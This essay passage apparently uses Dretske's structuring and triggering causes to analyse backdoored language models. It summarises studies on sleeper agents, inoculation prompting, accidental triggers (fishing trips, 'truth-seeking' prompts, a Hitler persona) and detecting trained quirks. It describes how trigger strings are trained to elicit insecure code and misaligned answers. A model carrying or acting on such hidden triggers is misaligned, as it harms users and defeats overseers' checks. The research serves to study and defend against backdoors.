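Backdoors suit Dretske's distinction because researchers control both the structuring cause and the triggering cause. They choose the training that links the string to insecure code, which is the structuring cause, and they choose whether to include the string in a request, which is the triggering cause. They can also repeat the training without the backdoor, whereas nobody could repeat a person's upbringing without a particular lesson. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive standard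 safety training, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

### Four cases

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 12,000 coding examples. In half of them, the request contained a special string and the answer was insecure code. The other half had secure code and no string. After training, the model gave misaligned (hostile or harmful) answers when the string was present and acceptable answers when it wasn't.

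To learn what each cause contributed, we need a second model without this training. Testing both models with and without the string gives four cases and four useful comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs | What we learn if the behavior differs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, with and without the trigger | The input | The trigger set off the behavior |
| Trained and untrained models, both with the trigger | The training | Training gave the trigger this effect |
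| Untrained model, with and without the trigger | The input | The trigger had some effect already |
| Trained and untrained models, both without the trigger | The training | Training changed the model's behavior in general |

With a perfect backdoor, only the first two comparisons show a difference. The other two help catch mistakes. If the trigger were the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a model without the backdoor training might misbehave too, so the training wouldn't account for all of the instruction's effect. Another mistake is to test a model only with the trigger. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) warns that researchers who do this can't tell whether the model has learned to respond to the trigger or to produce the behavior all the time.

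Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, ran all four cases with a cue that nobody had meant to be a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code written for users who said they needed it for teaching. A control model trained on secure code. Then they asked both models general questions, either plainly or with a note about preparing materials for a class. With the note, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. It almost never did so without the note, and the control model almost never did so in either case. (In GPT-4o, the same training and note produced a rate of only 0.3%.)

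We can combine the four results into one number, where M is a misaligned answer:

*[P(M | trained, trigger) − P(M | trained, no trigger)] − [P(M | control, trigger) − P(M | control, no trigger)]*

For GPT-4.1 this difference is about 7 percentage points. It measures how much the training changed the note's effect, which is close to what Dretske wanted a structuring cause to explain. If the note had raised misalignment by 7 points in both models, the difference would be zero, and the insecure code would explain none of the note's effect.

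The result still doesn't identify which part of the training mattered, because the control model saw neither insecure code nor requests that mentioned teaching. A stricter control would train a model on the same answers but mention teaching equally often with secure and insecure code, much like the phishing filter's training data in which 25 of the 50 messages of each kind had jumbled links. This would test whether the mention of teaching gained its effect because it accompanied insecure code.

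### The same answers under a different instruction

In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both, even in ordinary conversation. But when they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalize instead, it learned Spanish without the capitals. They call this use of instructions during training inoculation prompting.

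Inoculation also works when the two traits never occur together. A model trained on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

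Some models trained on Spanish answers later speak Spanish, and others don't. To explain the difference, we have to mention the instruction that came with the answers. When a model is being used, an instruction in its input is part of a triggering cause. This instruction was in the training input, so it is part of the structuring cause of the model's answers to later requests that don't contain it.

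Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A single logistic unit shows how this could happen. Suppose the unit gives the probability p that a model answers in Spanish. Its bias is −4, and an instruction to speak Spanish adds 8. Then p is about 0.018 without the instruction and 0.982 with it. A training step on a Spanish answer raises the bias by the learning rate times 1 − p. The bias therefore rises by 0.982 times the learning rate without the instruction and by 0.018 times the learning rate with it, which is about 55 times less.

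If this is right, a model should also change less when it trains on its own answers than on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, always with an instruction to answer trivia falsely. When they later gave it the same instruction and asked unrelated questions, it was misaligned about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and about 22% if Qwen3-32B had written them. This fits the prediction, but in a similar experiment, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

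Another explanation is that the model learns to speak Spanish only when it sees the instruction. In the logistic unit, the instruction's weight increases as much as the bias does, because the instruction is present in every example. That increase in weight has no effect when users leave the instruction out. This would happen with any fixed text, relevant or not. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites Riché and Warncke's earlier argument that fixed prompts can make many kinds of traits conditional in this way.

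Both effects may occur, but the second can't be the full explanation. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, an irrelevant string of characters didn't reduce later misalignment. An instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the code's errors didn't reduce it either. An instruction had to describe the unwanted behavior to have much effect.

### Cues that earlier training made meaningful

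Those instructions used ordinary words, which the model had presumably learned in pretraining. Tan and colleagues also tried two lines that had no connection with Spanish or capitals until training gave them one. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of these lines before every example. "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" suppressed capitals less well than the direct instruction did, and they don't know why.

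O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this on a larger scale with a new token that meant nothing to the model at first. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that behave badly in a context marked by the token and well everywhere else. They then trained it to give risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in the marked context, and tested it without the token.

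| | Misaligned answers on similar questions | Misaligned answers on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the documents | 21% | 17% |
| Without the documents | 49% | 41% |

The later training used the same advice and the same system prompts in both cases, so the earlier documents probably explain much of the difference. The second model also processed the token as several ordinary ones, so the documents weren't quite the only difference. The method didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and a plain inoculation prompt suppressed risky advice better.

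Both experiments are relevant to the objection that a state acquires its content too late to explain anything about training. "You are Bob" was already associated with Spanish when the second stage began, and this association changed what the model learned in that stage. In this case, something like content seems to come before the learning it is supposed to explain.

This doesn't rescue Dretske's account, because the same weights would have suppressed Spanish equally well if someone had typed them in by hand. But the experiments do show that what a cue was paired with in one stage of training can be a structuring cause of what a model learns in the next.

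### Triggers that nobody intended

Dubiński and colleagues found that training often creates triggers by accident. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. When a user asked how to make a quick buck, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned if the question included "in the maritime industry", and none were without that phrase.

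In this case, the trigger was in the training data. The researchers had paired fish with poison, and the association carried over to conversations unrelated to cooking. Other triggers never appeared in training. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

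Dubiński and colleagues found even stranger triggers using data from an earlier paper by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization". The data has 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. All 90 ask for the answer in the same unusual format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format, and behaved normally otherwise.

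The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they tested the models without this instruction, nine of ten almost never claimed to be Hitler, even when asked for their name in the unusual format. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seeds.

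Training can explain a trigger that nobody intended. If an electrician connected a thermostat to the garage door by mistake, her wiring would still be the structuring cause of the door's opening on a warm day. The comparison with the original GPT-4.1 shows that training on insecure code made the truth-seeking instruction harmful, whether or not the researchers intended this.

Such a trigger is harder to explain by recruitment, because the truth-seeking instruction wasn't in the training data and so was never paired with insecure code there. More likely, training on insecure code linked misbehavior to some internal state that the malicious instruction produced, and the truth-seeking instruction produces a similar state, perhaps because of what the model learned in pretraining. If models trained on the same data respond differently to "be funny", the data explains why such triggers are likely,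 and the seed helps explain which ones a particular model has.

Riché and colleagues provide some evidence that the instruction used in training is responsible. They tested four types of unintended trigger:

- a negation of the training instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"
- a sentence with the same structure, such as "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant"
- a harmless remark that shares a keyword with it, such as one about good and evil
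- a role related to the training data, such as working in a sports shop

Models trained with an inoculation prompt responded to all four types of trigger. The researchers then trained models on the same data without the prompt, temporarily attaching extra weights that already produced the bad behavior and removing them after training. In three sets of experiments, the simplest version of this method added no triggers of these types. An automated search for other triggers also found nothing new, though Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Two other, more elaborate versions left some triggers, but these were weaker than the ones the prompt left.

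### Whether a trigger has content

Researchers can compare the four cases if they know whether the trigger was present and what the model did. They don't need to know whether anything in the model represents the trigger. A backdoor trigger may therefore seem to have a trained effect but no content.

On Dretske's account, though, the case for saying the network's state has content is about as good as it was for the rat. Suppose some state C becomes active when the special string appears. If training makes C cause the model to write insecure code because the string accompanied insecure code in the training data, C acquires the function of indicating the string. It doesn't matter that the researchers chose the string arbitrarily, since the light in the rat's cage also predicted food only because an experimenter had arranged it.

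As with the rat, it is less clear what C represents. It might represent the string, or that insecure code is the right answer here. If C represents the presence of the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then C misrepresents the input when the negated instruction unintentionally triggers it. But if C represents something broader, such as talk of malice, it may be correct for both instructions. The bird that avoided viceroys as well as monarchs raised the same problem.

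In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that effective triggers share. They trained Qwen models of two sizes on bad advice with the malicious instruction, then tested them with many other system prompts. The smaller models were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% with the original instruction. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model began to answer and measured their similarity to the average activations for the training examples.

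This similarity was a better predictor of how often each prompt led to misalignment than the similarity of the prompts' wording was. The same was true of models that had learned to write in capitals with an instruction to capitalize.

| Behavior and model size | Rank correlation with similarity of activations | Rank correlation with similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
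| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The results fit the idea that different prompts work by producing a similar internal state. But the results are only correlations, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the prompts also asked for bad advice outright, which might have worked on an untrained model, and the correlations don't correct for that. Copying activations from a run with a trigger into a run without one would better test what the state does, but it wouldn't show that the state has content in Dretske's sense.

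Tan and colleagues' work on the special string is better evidence that content matters. They repeated the backdoor training with an instruction to be malicious "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". This largely prevented the string from causing misalignment later, even though the instruction didn't contain the string. Instructions that mentioned malice or unusual behavior but no trigger were much less effective. The model apparently treated the string as an instance of an unusual token, so the meaning of the description affected what the model learned.

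That is some evidence that the model already had a state for something like unusual tokens. If so, the state's content came from earlier training, and the backdoor training may not have given the string any content of its own.

Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior changed their predictions when researchers changed the behavior. "Tell me about yourself" (2025), by Betley and colleagues, found that backdoored models tend to agree that some feature of a user's message affects them in an unusual way. This agreement suggests that the model has information about its own disposition as well as about the trigger string. But agreeing with a statement is another output, with its own triggering and structuring causes. It is evidence of a backdoor only if models without one agree less often.

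### The same behavior from different training

The filters with learned and typed weights had different histories but the same weights. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues studied models with different histories and similar behavior. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Some methods used examples of the quirk, some used documents that described or implied it, and one built it into a stage of the model's original post-training.

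The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the trigger was present. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of a reference model's. Without the trigger, the quirk appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers, compared with 0.02% for models not trained to have it. So the models behaved much like one another in both conditions.

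They were much less alike when the researchers tried to detect the quirks from the models' internals. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which was not told the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. Its success rate varied widely between training methods, averaging 41.1% for the models trained by these methods and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirks by imitating the outputs of others. No training method consistently made detection easiest across quirks, tools and base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the variation.

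These figures measure how easily a tool can detect a quirk, not how far the models' weights or activations differ, and some of the variation may have little to do with the quirk. Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of the models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Some training methods may therefore have made the quirk harder to detect with this tool by damaging the model generally, without linking the trigger to the behavior differently.

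Still, two models that mention submarines equally often can differ in ways their training helps predict. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing interpretability tools on models trained by several methods, since a tool that finds a quirk in one model may miss the same quirk in another.
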